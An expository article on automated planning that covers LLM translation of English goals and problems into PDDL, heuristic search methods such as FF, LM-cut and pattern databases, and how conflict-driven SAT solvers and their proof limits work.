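Goals are the easiest part. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, gave six models from 2025 a domain file, a list of objects and 90 goals in plain English, many of them for testing video games. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the given domain, and the correct response to these was to explain why. The models were right in 92 to 96% of cases. Their most common mistake, made 18 times across the six models, was to write a PDDL goal for something inexpressible. They wrongly rejected an expressible goal nine times. One of the inexpressible goals was "Eliminate a bot with a shotgun", in a domain that covered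 weapons, ammunition and the health of the player and bots.

Complete problem files are harder to judge, because a file can be solvable and still describe the wrong task. If it leaves out one of the parcels, the planner will return a correct plan for delivering the others. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that on a benchmark called Planetarium, over 96% of the PDDL written by older models was syntactically correct, but only 25 to 34% had the right meaning. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a selection of Planetarium tasks, with up to three attempts at each. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 got the meaning right in 93 to 100% of cases.

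They did much worse when the problems involved numbers or time. Automatic checks accepted 93 to 100% of the files, but only 7 to 25% matched the reference file exactly. Typical faults were missing starting values and a missing or wrong statement of what the plan should minimise. Two different files can describe the same task, so the true error rate is probably lower than the exact-match figures suggest. The automatic checks can't establish the true rate, because one of them, a language model that compared each file with the English description, agreed with human judges on only 13 of 24 sampled files from the weaker GPT-4.1-mini.

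Domain files are the hardest part, because a mistake in an action affects every problem that uses it. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, had three models write domain files from English descriptions of eight domains. They took plans that worked in the correct domain and tried them in the generated one, and vice versa. The average success rate was 44 to 54%, and rose to 51 to 72% with the best type of feedback for each model. With one elaborate form of feedback, GPT-5 mini produced at least one file with a perfect score in every domain, but only 34 of its 160 attempts were perfect. These were small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones would probably do better. But the feedback came from a correct domain file, which a user who needs a new domain doesn't have.

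Some failures are cruder, such as writing Python instead of PDDL. In *AlgoPilot* (2026), where the models had to write both files, GLM-5 solved 47 to 55% of the tasks, while Qwen3-Coder solved under 8%, often because of this error. These failures were easy to detect because the planner never returned a valid plan for the wrong task.

Language models can also repair faulty domain files. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) used 12 domains in which other researchers had randomly added or removed preconditions and effects. Each domain came with test plans, some that should work and some that should fail. A conventional repair program always passes every test, but it finds the smallest set of changes that does so and doesn't use the meanings of names. It scored 0.49 on a scale where 1 means finding exactly the original errors. The best language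 model scored 0.87, presumably because it could use names like "pick-up" to infer what actions should do. But its repairs passed only 82% of the tests on average, and the best result for any model given the tests was 92%.

Vallati, Barták and colleagues concluded in *Knowledge Engineering for Planning and Scheduling in the LLM Era* (2025) that human expertise and separate checking programs were still indispensable. The newer results weaken that conclusion for simple problem files but support it for domain files. Balyo and colleagues divide the work accordingly. An expert writes the domain file for a game once, software reads the starting state from the game, and the language model translates only the goals, of which there may be hundreds.

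## How planners compute heuristics from the problem description

The PDDL files for the delivery robot describe the rooms, parcels, actions and goal, but not what to try first. In GPS and Soar, people supplied much of that guidance. Since the late 1990s, most successful planners have computed it from the problem description. They leave out part of the problem, solve the easier version, and use the cost of that solution to estimate how far a state is from the goal.

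### Greedy best-first search and A*

During a search, a planner keeps a list of states it has reached but not yet *expanded*, meaning it has not tried the actions available in them. To decide which state to expand next, it can use *g*, the cost of the actions that led to a state, and *h*, the estimated cost of reaching the goal from there.

*Greedy best-first search* expands the state with the lowest *h*. The A* algorithm, which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968, expands the state with the lowest *g* + *h*. Suppose state X took 9 steps to reach and has an estimated 2 to go, while state Y took 3 and has an estimated 5 to go. Greedy search expands X because 2 is less than 5, while A* expands Y because 3 + 5 is less than 9 + 2.

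A* returns a plan with the lowest possible cost if *h* is *admissible*, meaning it never overestimates. To see why, suppose A* is about to return a plan with a cost of 12 when there is one with a cost of 10. Some state on the lower-cost plan is still on the list. Since *h* doesn't overestimate, that state's *g* + *h* is at most 10, so A* would have expanded it first. Greedy search has no such guarantee, but it usually finds some plan much sooner. *Weighted A** is a compromise that uses *g* + *W* × *h*. If *h* is admissible, the cost of its plans is at most *W* times the lowest possible.

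### Graphplan's layers

A small delivery problem can illustrate how planners compute *h*. A truck is at A and a package is at B, with a direct road between each pair of the locations A, B and C. The truck can drive, load and unload, and each action counts as one step. The goals are to have the package at C and the truck at A. The shortest plan has five steps: drive to B, load, drive to C, unload, and drive back to A.

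Graphplan, which Avrim Blum and Merrick Furst introduced in 1995, was much faster than earlier planners. It builds layers of facts, where each layer contains everything that might be true after one more step. If we ignore conflicts between facts, the layers for the truck are:

- **Layer 0:** truck at A, package at B
- **Layer 1:** also truck at B, truck at C
- **Layer 2:** also package in truck
- **Layer 3:** also package at C

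Both goals are in layer 3, but no three-step plan exists, because the truck can't be in several places at once. Graphplan therefore marks pairs of facts that can't be true together. With these marks, the two goals become compatible only in layer 5. Graphplan then searches backwards through the layers for a plan.

### Ignoring what actions delete

Drew McDermott, and independently Blai Bonet, Gábor Loerincs and Héctor Geffner, computed heuristics from the *delete relaxation* of a planning problem, which is the same problem with every delete list emptied. The relaxed problem has no conflicts because facts that become true stay true. After driving from A to B, for example, the truck is in both places.

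The heuristic h⁺ is the cost of an optimal plan for the relaxed problem. It is admissible because every real plan also works in the relaxed problem, where no action can remove a fact that a later one needs. In the example, h⁺ is 4, for driving to B, loading, driving to C and unloading. The truck needs no action to return to A because the relaxed problem still counts it as being there.

Calculating h⁺ is NP-hard, so planners approximate it. Bonet and Geffner (2001), in *Planning as heuristic search*, describe how their planner HSP does this by estimating a cost for each fact *p* from the current state *s*:

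```
cost(p) = 0                               if p is true in s
cost(p) = the minimum, over all actions a that add p, of
          1 + cost(preconditions of a)    otherwise
```

A planner can define the cost of a set of facts, such as an action's preconditions or the goals, as the *highest* cost of any fact in the set, which gives the heuristic h_max, or as the *sum* of the facts' costs, which gives h_add. It starts with a cost of infinity for every fact that isn't true yet and lowers the costs until they stop changing, which takes polynomial time.

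| Fact | h_max | h_add |
|---|---|---|
| Truck at A, package at B | 0 | 0 |
| Truck at B, truck at C | 1 each | 1 each |
| Package in truck | 1 + max(1, 0) = 2 | 1 + (1 + 0) = 2 |
| Package at C | 1 + max(1, 2) = 3 | 1 + (1 + 2) = 4 |
| Both goals | max(3, 0) = 3 | 4 + 0 = 4 |

h_max is admissible, since achieving several facts costs at least as much as achieving the hardest of them. But it ignores all the others. If there are ten packages at B instead of one, the real cost rises to 23 and h_max is still 3. h_add has the opposite fault. It charges each package separately for the same two drives, so its estimate for ten packages is 40.

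HSP used h_add in the first planning competition, in 1998. In the main round it solved 82 of 140 problems, while its three rivals, all based on Graphplan or SAT solving, solved 63 or 64 each. HSP was slower than two of them, and one rival beat it in a second round of 15 problems. HSP used hill climbing, as Soar did in the eight puzzle. Bonet and Geffner later got better results from weighted A* with *W* = 5.

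### FF's relaxed plan

FF, short for Fast-Forward, avoids counting shared actions twice by constructing a plan for the relaxed problem. Hoffmann and Nebel (2001), in *The FF Planning System*, proved that Graphplan can do this in polynomial time. Without delete lists, actions don't conflict, so Graphplan's backward search never has to undo a choice.

In the example, the package first appears at C in layer 3. Unloading it there requires the truck at C and the package in the truck. To get the package into the truck, FF chooses the loading action at B, which requires the truck at B. It then adds a drive from A to B and a drive from A to C. The relaxed plan has four actions, so h_FF is 4. A real truck couldn't make both drives from A, but in the relaxed problem it never leaves. For ten packages, the relaxed plan has two drives, ten loadings and ten unloadings, so h_FF is 22, only one less than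 the real cost. (h_FF isn't admissible, because FF doesn't always find the shortest relaxed plan.)

FF also uses the relaxed plan to pick out *helpful actions*, roughly those the relaxed plan would use first. If there were an unrelated package at A, loading it would not be in the relaxed plan, so FF would not try it.

Its search method is *enforced hill-climbing*. From the current state, FF searches breadth-first until it finds a state with a lower *h*, commits to the actions that lead there, and repeats the search from that state. In the example, driving to B leaves *h* at 4, because *h* now counts the return to A. Loading the package lowers *h* to 3, so FF commits to both actions. Each of the remaining three actions reduces *h* by 1. If enforced hill-climbing fails, FF discards its work and starts over from the initial state with greedy best-first search.

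FF outperformed every other fully automatic planner in the 2000 competition. It calculates each estimate by itself and contains no advice for any particular domain. But Hoffmann and Nebel developed it by watching how it behaved on eight standard domains, and they acknowledge that this biased the design towards those examples.

### Landmarks

Fast Downward, a joint winner in 2004, describes a state with variables that each take one of several values, such as the truck's position. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2006) applies the delete relaxation by letting a variable have several values at once. Fast Downward can also prioritize helpful actions without discarding the rest, which is safer than FF's method if the relaxed plan is misleading.

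Silvia Richter and Matthias Westphal built LAMA on Fast Downward for the 2008 competition. It combines h_FF with *landmarks*, which are facts that must be true at some point in every plan, such as the package being in the truck. LAMA uses the landmarks it has not yet reached to estimate the remaining distance to the goal.

Helmert and Domshlak (2009), in *Landmarks, Critical Paths and Abstractions*, used a related idea to build an admissible heuristic called LM-cut. For them a landmark is a set of actions, at least one of which must appear in every plan. The example has these four:

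- Unload the package at C.
- Load the package at B.
- Drive to B, from A or C.
- Drive to C, from A or B.

No action is in two of these sets, so every plan costs at least 4. When landmarks overlap, adding their costs could count one action twice. LM-cut prevents this by working on one landmark at a time. It uses the h_max costs to find a landmark, adds the cost of its cheapest action to the estimate, and subtracts that amount from the cost of every action in the landmark. It repeats this until h_max is zero.

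Driving back to A is a fifth landmark. LM-cut misses this one because it computes landmarks from the relaxed problem, where the truck is always at A. For the same reason, its estimate can never exceed h⁺.

### Pattern databases and merge-and-shrink

Other heuristics do account for the truck leaving A. One, h², is like h_max but estimates costs for pairs of facts as well as single facts. It gives the correct answer of 5 in the example because it treats "truck at A and package at C" as a pair.

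*Abstraction heuristics* keep the delete lists and simplify the states instead. A *pattern database* keeps only a few variables, known as a pattern, and ignores the rest. The planner computes the exact cost of reaching the goal from every state of this smaller problem and stores the results in a table. The basic difficulty in choosing patterns, as Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, is that larger ones give better estimates but their tables grow exponentially.

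With ten packages, the truck problem has 3 × 4¹⁰ = 3,145,728 combinations of positions. A pattern containing the truck and the first package has 12 states and a cost of 5 from the start. Each of the other nine packages can have its own pattern, with four states and a cost of 2 for loading and unloading. No action counts toward the cost of more than one pattern, so the planner can add the costs to get 5 + 9 × 2 = 23, which is the cost of an optimal plan. More generally, *cost partitioning* divides the cost of each action among several heuristics so that their sum remains admissible.

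| | One package | Ten packages |
|---|---|---|
| h_max | 3 | 3 |
| h_add | 4 | 40 |
| h_FF | 4 | 22 |
| LM-cut | 4 | 22 |
| Patterns chosen above | 5 | 23 |
| **Real cost** | **5** | **23** |

The patterns do best here partly because we chose them to suit the problem. Ten patterns with one package each and no truck would give an estimate of only 20. *Accuracy of Admissible Heuristic Functions in Selected Planning Domains* (Helmert and Mattmüller, 2008) reports a similar contrast in standard domains. Sums of pattern databases and h⁺ usually stay in proportion to the real cost, while single pattern databases and the family that includes h_max and h² can be too low by an arbitrarily large factor.

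*Merge-and-shrink* can keep a little information from every variable, whereas a pattern either includes a variable or ignores it. The method starts with a small abstraction for each variable and combines them step by step. Whenever the combined abstraction gets too big, the method shrinks it by treating some states as the same.

Helmert and Domshlak give an example where this matters. Any one of *n* devices can be used to achieve a goal, and setting up a device costs 1. If a pattern leaves out even one device, the planner treats that device as ready, and the estimate is 0. Merge-and-shrink needs only two abstract states, "no device is ready" and "some device is ready", to get the correct estimate of 1. They also proved that merge-and-shrink can always match an estimate based on landmarks of the relaxed problem, and that pattern databases of reasonable size sometimes can't. In practice, though,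 finding an abstraction that is both small and informative is hard.

### Choosing what to relax

John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, argued that a search process can use heuristics and still be general, because there are general methods for generating them. The main one is to relax constraints, as when ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance to the exit. Planners largely support this argument, since FF can compute a heuristic for trucks, blocks or satellites from the PDDL files alone. But FF doesn't choose what to relax. Leon Lang, in a comment on the post, doubted that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction, and the history of planning suggests that this is a serious gap. If a planner ignores too little, the relaxed problem is as hard as the original, and if it ignores too much, the estimate is useless. People found the useful relaxations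 in between. Gestrin and Seipp (2026), who had language models write new heuristics in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, say that FF, LM-cut and merge-and-shrink each took years of theoretical work and hand-tuning. Wentworth also suggested that heuristics depend on the environment but not much on the goal. Planners are poor evidence for that, because they recompute their estimates for each goal.

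### Coverage from 1998 to 2023

In *Planner Museum*, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) reran 29 planners from past competitions on modern computers, with limits of 30 minutes and 4 GiB of memory per problem. They used 42 competition domains and scaled up the problems to challenge recent planners. With 30 problems per domain, the maximum score is 1,260.

| Planner | Competition | Problems solved |
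|---|---|---|
| HSP | 1998 | 37 |
| FF | 2000 | 537 |
| Fast Downward | 2004 | 379 |
| LAMA | 2008 | 644 |
| LAMA, updated | 2011 | 781 |
| Saarplan | 2018 | 926 |
| Levitron | 2023 | 953 |

FF had the best total of any planner released before 2008, and LAMA, which overtook it, uses FF's heuristic. In the 2023 competition, the latest one in the comparison, LAMA still came fourth of 22 for plan quality and beat every entrant in the speed track. Later planners solve more problems overall, partly by combining several methods. Saarplan, for example, is a *portfolio*, which runs different planners on the same problem.

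Newer planners aren't better at everything. System R, from 2000, solved all 30 problems in the Scanalyzer domain, where almost no other planner solved more than 20. Lequen and colleagues left out the SGPlan family. When they inspected the code of its 2008 entry, they found that it relied on domain-specific knowledge, which was unfair in a competition for domain-independent planners. So high coverage on familiar domains isn't enough to show that a planner is general.

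### Misleading estimates and dead ends

Joerg Hoffmann, one of FF's developers, later investigated why the delete relaxation works so well. A search guided by *h* can get stuck in a *local minimum*, where every way out first passes through states with higher *h*. It can also lose time on a *bench*, a flat region where *h* stays the same before it can fall. The worst case is a *dead end*, a state from which the goal is unreachable. The planner can discard a dead end if the relaxed problem is also unsolvable from that state, but otherwise it may keep searching there for a long time.

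Hoffmann (2005), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, analysed 30 standard domains, assuming that the planner could calculate h⁺ exactly:

- In 24 domains, h⁺ recognises every dead end, or there are none.
- In 17 of those 24, a planner can escape any local minimum within a fixed number of steps, however large the problem is. Thirteen have no local minima at all.
- In 12 of those 17, there is also a fixed limit on the number of steps needed to leave a bench.

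In these last 12 domains, enforced hill-climbing with h⁺ takes polynomial time, because each breadth-first search stops at a fixed depth. FF's approximation detects the same dead ends as h⁺, and in experiments it was similar to h⁺ in other respects in many of the domains.

This explains much of FF's success, but the benchmark domains are easier than planning in general. Hoffmann and Nebel observed that for almost all of the benchmarks used at the time, a domain-specific program could find *some* plan in polynomial time. The analysis therefore shows that a general planner can exploit the simple structure of these domains without being told what it is, but there is no reason to expect the same structure in every domain a user might describe.

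Sokoban is a harder domain, in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse and can't pull them. If a box that belongs elsewhere is in a corner, the relaxation reveals the dead end, because no push can move the box even when the planner ignores delete lists. But suppose two boxes are in a corridor one square wide, with an empty square between them. Both must go to the far end, and the player is behind the first box, with no way round. Pushing the first box fills the gap, and the player can't push two boxes at once. In the relaxed problem, the gap still counts as empty after the box moves into it, so the player can walk through and push the second box out of the way. The estimate is therefore finite, and the planner misses the dead end.

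Hoffmann and Nebel proved that checking whether a problem has dead ends is PSPACE-complete, so a planner that did this beforehand would face a task as hard as planning itself. In 2001, Bonet and Geffner noted that general planners were still well behind programs written specifically for Sokoban and similar puzzles.

### Width

Nir Lipovetzky and Geffner found that many of these problems are easy even without an estimate of the distance to the goal. Their algorithm, Iterated Width (IW), runs breadth-first search in rounds. The first round keeps a state only if some fact is true for the first time in the search. The second also keeps a state if some pair of facts is true together for the first time, and later rounds do the same with larger groups.

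Suppose the only goal in the truck example is to have the package at C. In the first round, IW keeps the states with the truck at B and at C, and then the state with the package in the truck at B. If the truck now drives to C, no single fact is new, because earlier states already had the truck at C or the package in the truck. IW discards the state and the round fails. In the second round, the pair "truck at C, package in truck" is new, so IW keeps the state and finds the plan. The problem's *effective width* is therefore 2. With 1,000 facts there are about half a million pairs, so the second round is feasible even if the number of possible states is astronomical.

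Lipovetzky and Geffner (2012), in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, split benchmark problems from 37 domains into 37,921 single-goal problems. On average across domains, 37% had an effective width of 1, 51% had a width of 2, and 12% had a higher one. The table shows how many problems each method solved.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| IW | 34,627 |
| Greedy best-first search with h_add | 34,849 |
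| Iterative deepening | 9,010 |
| Breadth-first search | 8,762 |

IW did almost as well as the heuristic search, although it uses the goal only to check whether it can stop. The totals somewhat overstate its performance, because 21,859 of the problems come from a single domain, Visitall, where the width is always 1. Without that domain, IW solved 79% of the problems. In a few domains, most problems had a width above 2, including 91% of those in Barman. In Sokoban, 27% of problems had a width above 2.

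Most real planning problems have several goals, so Lipovetzky and Geffner ran IW repeatedly, adding one goal at a time and keeping the goals already achieved. This method solved 21 of 22 problems in the Depots domain and 27 of 30 in Elevators, while greedy search with h_add solved 11 and 16. It can get stuck if it achieves a goal in a way that makes the others impossible, because it never backtracks to an earlier goal.

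These results suggest that much of the difficulty comes from combining goals. They also weaken the case that heuristics alone explain the success of modern planners. Low width may partly reflect how people chose to describe the domains, since IW measures novelty by the facts in the description.

### When an almost perfect heuristic isn't enough

Finding an optimal plan can be much harder than finding any plan. In the Gripper domain, a robot with two hands carries balls from one room to another. FF solves all 20 standard problems in a few milliseconds, but two of the best planners for finding optimal plans solved no more than eight, and plain breadth-first search could solve those too.

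Helmert and Röger (2008), in *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, showed that even a better heuristic often can't fix this. They considered a heuristic that is never wrong by more than a small constant *c*. This is far better than planners can hope for in most domains, and in some, computing such a heuristic efficiently would imply that P = NP.

Before A* can return a plan of cost *C*, it has to expand every state it can reach whose *g* + *h* is less than *C*, in case one of them leads to a lower-cost plan. At every state on an optimal plan, *g* plus the actual remaining cost is exactly *C*. If *h* is too low by 1 at every state before the goal, *g* + *h* is *C* − 1 at each of them, so A* has to expand all of these states on every optimal plan.

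Gripper has a huge number of cheapest plans, because the robot can carry the balls in any order. With *n* balls, the number of reachable states is

```
2 × (2ⁿ + 2n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ + n(n − 1) × 2ⁿ⁻²)
```

where the three terms in brackets cover the cases in which the robot is carrying no balls, one ball or two. For 10 balls this comes to 68,608 states, and for 20 balls to about 243 million. If *n* is even, an error of 1 forces A* to expand about half of them. If *n* is odd, it has to expand all but three. With an error of 3 or more, A* has hardly any advantage over breadth-first search.

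The same thing happens in other domains. If the task is to move the top block of a tower to the bottom, a heuristic error of 1 forces A* to expand 17,045 states for a tower of 10 blocks and more than 103 million for a tower of 15. Earlier analyses were more optimistic because they assumed that different sequences of actions never lead to the same state, which is not true in any of the common planning benchmarks.

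Helmert and Röger concluded that, beyond a certain point, researchers should improve other parts of the search instead of the heuristic. One option is to exploit symmetry. The balls in Gripper are interchangeable, so a planner can record how many are in each room and which of the robot's hands are full, rather than where each ball is. For 20 balls, this reduces the number of states from 243 million to 160.

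## How conflict-driven SAT solvers work and where they fail

Planners such as FF guide their search by estimating how far a state is from the goal. When a SAT solver is used for planning, the goal is part of the formula, and the solver makes no such estimate. It assigns values to variables until it reaches a contradiction, works out which choices caused it, and adds a constraint that rules out that combination for the rest of the search.

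### Clauses and resolution

A *literal* is a true-or-false variable or its negation, such as *x* or ¬*x*. A *clause* consists of literals joined by "or", so it is true if at least one of them is true. SAT solvers normally take a formula in *conjunctive normal form*, which consists of clauses joined by "and", so a solution has to make every clause true. For example, the rule that a robot carrying a parcel does not have an empty hand becomes the clause (¬carrying ∨ ¬empty).

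The *resolution rule* combines two clauses that disagree about one variable:

```
from (B ∨ x) and (C ∨ ¬x), derive (B ∨ C)
```

If *x* is false, B must be true, and if *x* is true, C must be true, so at least one of B and C must be true. If a formula has no solution, repeated resolution can always derive the *empty clause*, which has no literals and so can't be true. Such a derivation is called a *refutation*. Green's planner QA3 used a version of resolution for first-order logic.

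### Backtracking with unit propagation

The basic search method is DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who developed it in the early 1960s. It repeats these steps:

1. If all but one of a clause's literals are false and the last has no value yet, make that one true. This is *unit propagation*, and the solver continues until it can't set any more variables this way.
2. If a clause is false, go back to the latest choice with an untried alternative and try that. If there is none, report that the formula has no solution.
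3. If every variable has a value and no clause is false, report the solution.
4. Otherwise, choose a variable and give it a value. This is a *decision*.

Each decision starts a new *decision level*, which also includes the values that follow from it by unit propagation.

DPLL keeps no record of why a choice failed. Suppose a decision at level 22 conflicts only with the one at level 1. The search can then repeat the same conflict for each combination of values of the 20 irrelevant decisions in between, up to about a million times.

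### Learning from a conflict

In the mid-1990s, João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah built a solver called GRASP that avoids this repetition. Their method, now known as *conflict-driven clause learning* or CDCL, is the basis of most modern SAT solvers. Here is a formula with four clauses:

1. ¬x₁ ∨ x₂
2. ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ x₄
3. ¬x₃ ∨ x₅
4. ¬x₄ ∨ ¬x₅

Suppose the solver first decides that x₁ is true and then that x₃ is true.

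| Variable | Value | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | True | 1 | Decision |
| x₂ | True | 1 | Clause 1, because x₁ is true |
| x₃ | True | 2 | Decision |
| x₄ | True | 2 | Clause 2, because x₂ and x₃ are true |
| x₅ | True | 2 | Clause 3, because x₃ is true |

Clause 4 is now false. The reasons in the table form an *implication graph*, in which arrows lead to each propagated variable from the variables that forced its value. The solver follows the arrows backwards from the conflict, using resolution:

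1. It starts with the false clause, (¬x₄ ∨ ¬x₅).
2. Clause 3 forced x₅, so the solver resolves the two clauses and gets (¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄).
3. Clause 2 forced x₄, so the solver resolves again and gets (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃).

It stops here because only one variable in the clause, x₃, was assigned at the current decision level. This variable is the *first unique implication point*: every path from the latest decision to the conflict passes through it, and it is the closest such point to the conflict.

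The solver adds (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) to the formula. It then *backjumps* to the highest level among the clause's other variables, which is level 1, and erases all later values. Since x₂ is still true, the new clause forces x₃ to be false. Making x₄ false then satisfies every clause, whatever the value of x₅.

If there had been 20 irrelevant decisions between x₁ and x₃, the solver would have jumped back over all of them. The learned clause also doesn't contain x₁, so it will apply even if x₂ becomes true for some other reason.

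In this example the first unique implication point is the decision, but it can also come after the decision. *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers* (Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik, 2008) gives an example with a conflict at level 5. Stopping at the first unique implication point produces a clause of two literals and a jump back to level 2, while tracing the conflict all the way to the decision produces a clause of three literals and a jump back only to level 3. The shorter clause also rules out more assignments, a quarter of the total rather than an eighth.

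A learned clause refers to particular variables in one formula and is normally no use for the next, whereas Soar's chunks can apply to other problems.

Learned clauses follow from the original formula, so they never remove a solution. They also make a "no" answer easy to check. The solver prints the clauses it learned, and a separate program tests each one by assuming it is false and applying unit propagation. For (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃), the checker sets x₂ and x₃ to true, which forces x₄ and x₅ and makes clause 4 false.

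Such checks matter because solvers have bugs. *SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers disqualified six of 64 entries for returning assignments that did not satisfy the formula, and moved another four out of the main category because of invalid proofs.

### Choosing variables and discarding clauses

The solver still has to choose which variable to decide next. Older solvers tried to satisfy as many clauses as possible, which took a lot of computation at every step. Chaff, released in 2001, introduced a rule that takes much less computation. Each variable has an activity score, and the solver raises the scores of variables involved in a conflict, regularly shrinks all scores, and picks the unassigned variable with the highest score. This focuses the search on variables involved in recent conflicts. If scores shrink by 5% per conflict, one that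 happened 50 conflicts ago counts only about 8% as much as the latest.

Chaff also made propagation faster by *watching* two literals in each clause. As long as neither is false, the clause can't force a variable's value, so the solver can skip it.

Many solvers choose values by *phase saving*, which gives a variable the value it last had. A backjump can erase values in parts of the formula unrelated to the conflict, and phase saving restores them quickly.

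Each learned clause adds work to every later step, as learned rules do in Soar and PRODIGY, so solvers delete most of them. The solver Glucose ranks clauses by the number of different decision levels among their literals and gives priority to keeping those with few. Solvers also restart the search from time to time, keeping the remaining clauses and the variable scores.

The solver builds its activity scores, saved values and learned clauses during the current run, using rules that don't depend on what the variables stand for. People designed these rules and tuned them on collections of formulas, but a user doesn't have to add any advice.

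### Planning, hardware and mathematics

In 1992, Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed translating planning problems into SAT. The translation fixes the number of steps, *k*, and has a variable for every fact at every point in time and for every action at every step. The clauses describe the following:

- the facts at the start;
- the goals after step *k*;
- the preconditions and effects of each action;
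- which actions can't happen together;
- the possible causes of each change, such as "if the package was at B and no longer is, the truck loaded it there".

The last group solves the frame problem in the same way as Haas's axioms.

In the earlier example, a truck has to carry a package from B to C and return to A. There are seven possible facts and 12 possible actions, so a formula for five steps has 7 × 6 + 12 × 5 = 102 variables. The planner tries one step, then two, and so on. The formulas for one to four steps have no solution, and the solution for five steps contains the plan. To change the goal, the user changes only the clauses for the final facts.

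Kautz and Selman's planner SATPLAN came first among the optimal planners in the 2004 planning competition, but the formulas can get very large. The delivery problem with 100 rooms and 1,000 parcels has 210,000 possible actions, so 50 steps would require 10.5 million variables for the actions alone. The method also can't show that no plan exists unless there is a known limit on how long a plan might have to be.

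*Bounded model checking*, introduced in 1999, uses almost the same translation to look for faults in hardware. The start is the circuit's initial state, the steps are clock cycles, and the goal is an error, such as two devices using the same connection at once. A solution is a sequence of inputs that triggers the error. If there is none, the error cannot occur within the *k* cycles checked, though it might occur later.

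Mathematicians have also used SAT solvers to settle open questions. One was whether it is possible to colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² all have the same colour. In SAT, each number has a variable that is true for red and false for blue. The triple 3, 4, 5 gives two clauses:

```
(x3 ∨ x4 ∨ x5)        not all blue
(¬x3 ∨ ¬x4 ∨ ¬x5)     not all red
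```

Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed in 2016 that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured with two colours so that no Pythagorean triple (a² + b² = c²) is all one colour, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. There are about 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour 7,825 numbers, too many to try one by one. The researchers split the problem into a million parts and used 800 processor cores to show in about two days that none had a solution. The proof took up almost 200 terabytes, and a separate program checked it.

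This success depended partly on the considerable work people put into designing special heuristics to split the problem into parts that the general solver could refute.

SAT solvers can nevertheless be applied to many kinds of problem. Froleyks and colleagues list 1,260 new formulas for the 2020 competition, from sources including cryptography, timetabling, baseball line-ups and discrete geometry.

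### The pigeonhole principle

A basic CDCL solver derives every clause it learns through a series of resolution steps, so when it reports that a formula has no solution, it has produced a resolution refutation. If the shortest such refutation is extremely long, the solver must take an extremely long time, whatever heuristics it uses.

In 1985, Armin Haken proved that some simple formulas have this problem. They state that *n* + 1 pigeons can each have one of *n* holes without any two sharing. The variable pᵢⱼ means that pigeon *i* is in hole *j*. For three pigeons and two holes, there are two kinds of clause:

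- Each pigeon has a hole, as in (p₁₁ ∨ p₁₂).
- No two pigeons share a hole, as in (¬p₁₁ ∨ ¬p₂₁).

It is obviously impossible to give each pigeon its own hole when there are more pigeons than holes, but Haken showed that the length of the shortest resolution refutation grows exponentially with the number of holes. In *Proof Complexity and SAT Solving*, Buss and Nordström (2019) write that resolution "really cannot count", and they describe later results showing that the formulas stay hard for resolution when more pigeons are added, even though the claim becomes more obviously false.

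A solver that works with inequalities can count. If true is 1 and false is 0, the refutation for three pigeons is short:

1. Each pigeon has a hole, so its variables add up to at least 1. Adding these inequalities for three pigeons gives a total of at least 3.
2. For hole 1, no two pigeons share, so p₁₁ + p₂₁ ≤ 1, p₁₁ + p₃₁ ≤ 1 and p₂₁ + p₃₁ ≤ 1. Adding these gives 2(p₁₁ + p₂₁ + p₃₁) ≤ 3.
3. Dividing by 2 gives p₁₁ + p₂₁ + p₃₁ ≤ 1.5. The left side is a whole number, so it is at most 1.
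4. The same is true of hole 2, so the total is at most 2, which contradicts step 1.

This kind of reasoning is known as *cutting planes*, and for pigeonhole formulas the number of steps grows only polynomially.

Counting arguments also come up in practical problems. In the Gripper domain, a planner looking for the shortest plan to carry 20 balls with two hands has to rule out doing it in nine trips. This requires a pigeonhole argument, because nine trips provide only 18 places for the 20 balls.

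Haken's theorem does not depend on unproven assumptions about complexity, so it would hold even if P were equal to NP. A faster algorithm for these formulas has to use something other than resolution. The theorem applies only to formulas without a solution, so it does not rule out a solver quickly finding a solution when one exists.

### Stronger reasoning and symmetry

Cutting planes are stronger than resolution, so we might expect solvers that use them to do better overall. *Pseudo-Boolean Competition 2026* (Roussel, 2026) gives results for problems stated as inequalities, including results for two versions of the solver Sat4j that use different reasoning.

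| Version of Sat4j | Problems with a solution | Problems without one | Total out of 492 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 115 | 143 | 258 |
| Cutting planes | 68 | 151 | 219 |

The cutting-planes version was slightly better at showing that no solution exists, which is where its stronger proofs should help. It was much worse at finding solutions, probably because its steps take more computation. RoundingSat, which also uses cutting planes, solved up to 393 of the same problems, so this weakness isn't inherent to the approach.

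Another remedy is to remove symmetry. The holes in the pigeonhole problem are interchangeable, like the balls in Gripper, so with 20 holes every arrangement has up to 2.4 × 10¹⁸ equivalent versions. CDCL has no general way to recognise that it has already refuted an equivalent case. A symmetry tool can add a clause putting pigeon 1 in hole 1, because renaming the holes would turn any solution into one that satisfies this clause.

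The added clause preserves whether a solution exists, but it does not follow from the formula because it rules out some possible solutions. Adding such clauses takes the solver beyond ordinary resolution, so Haken's theorem no longer applies to it.

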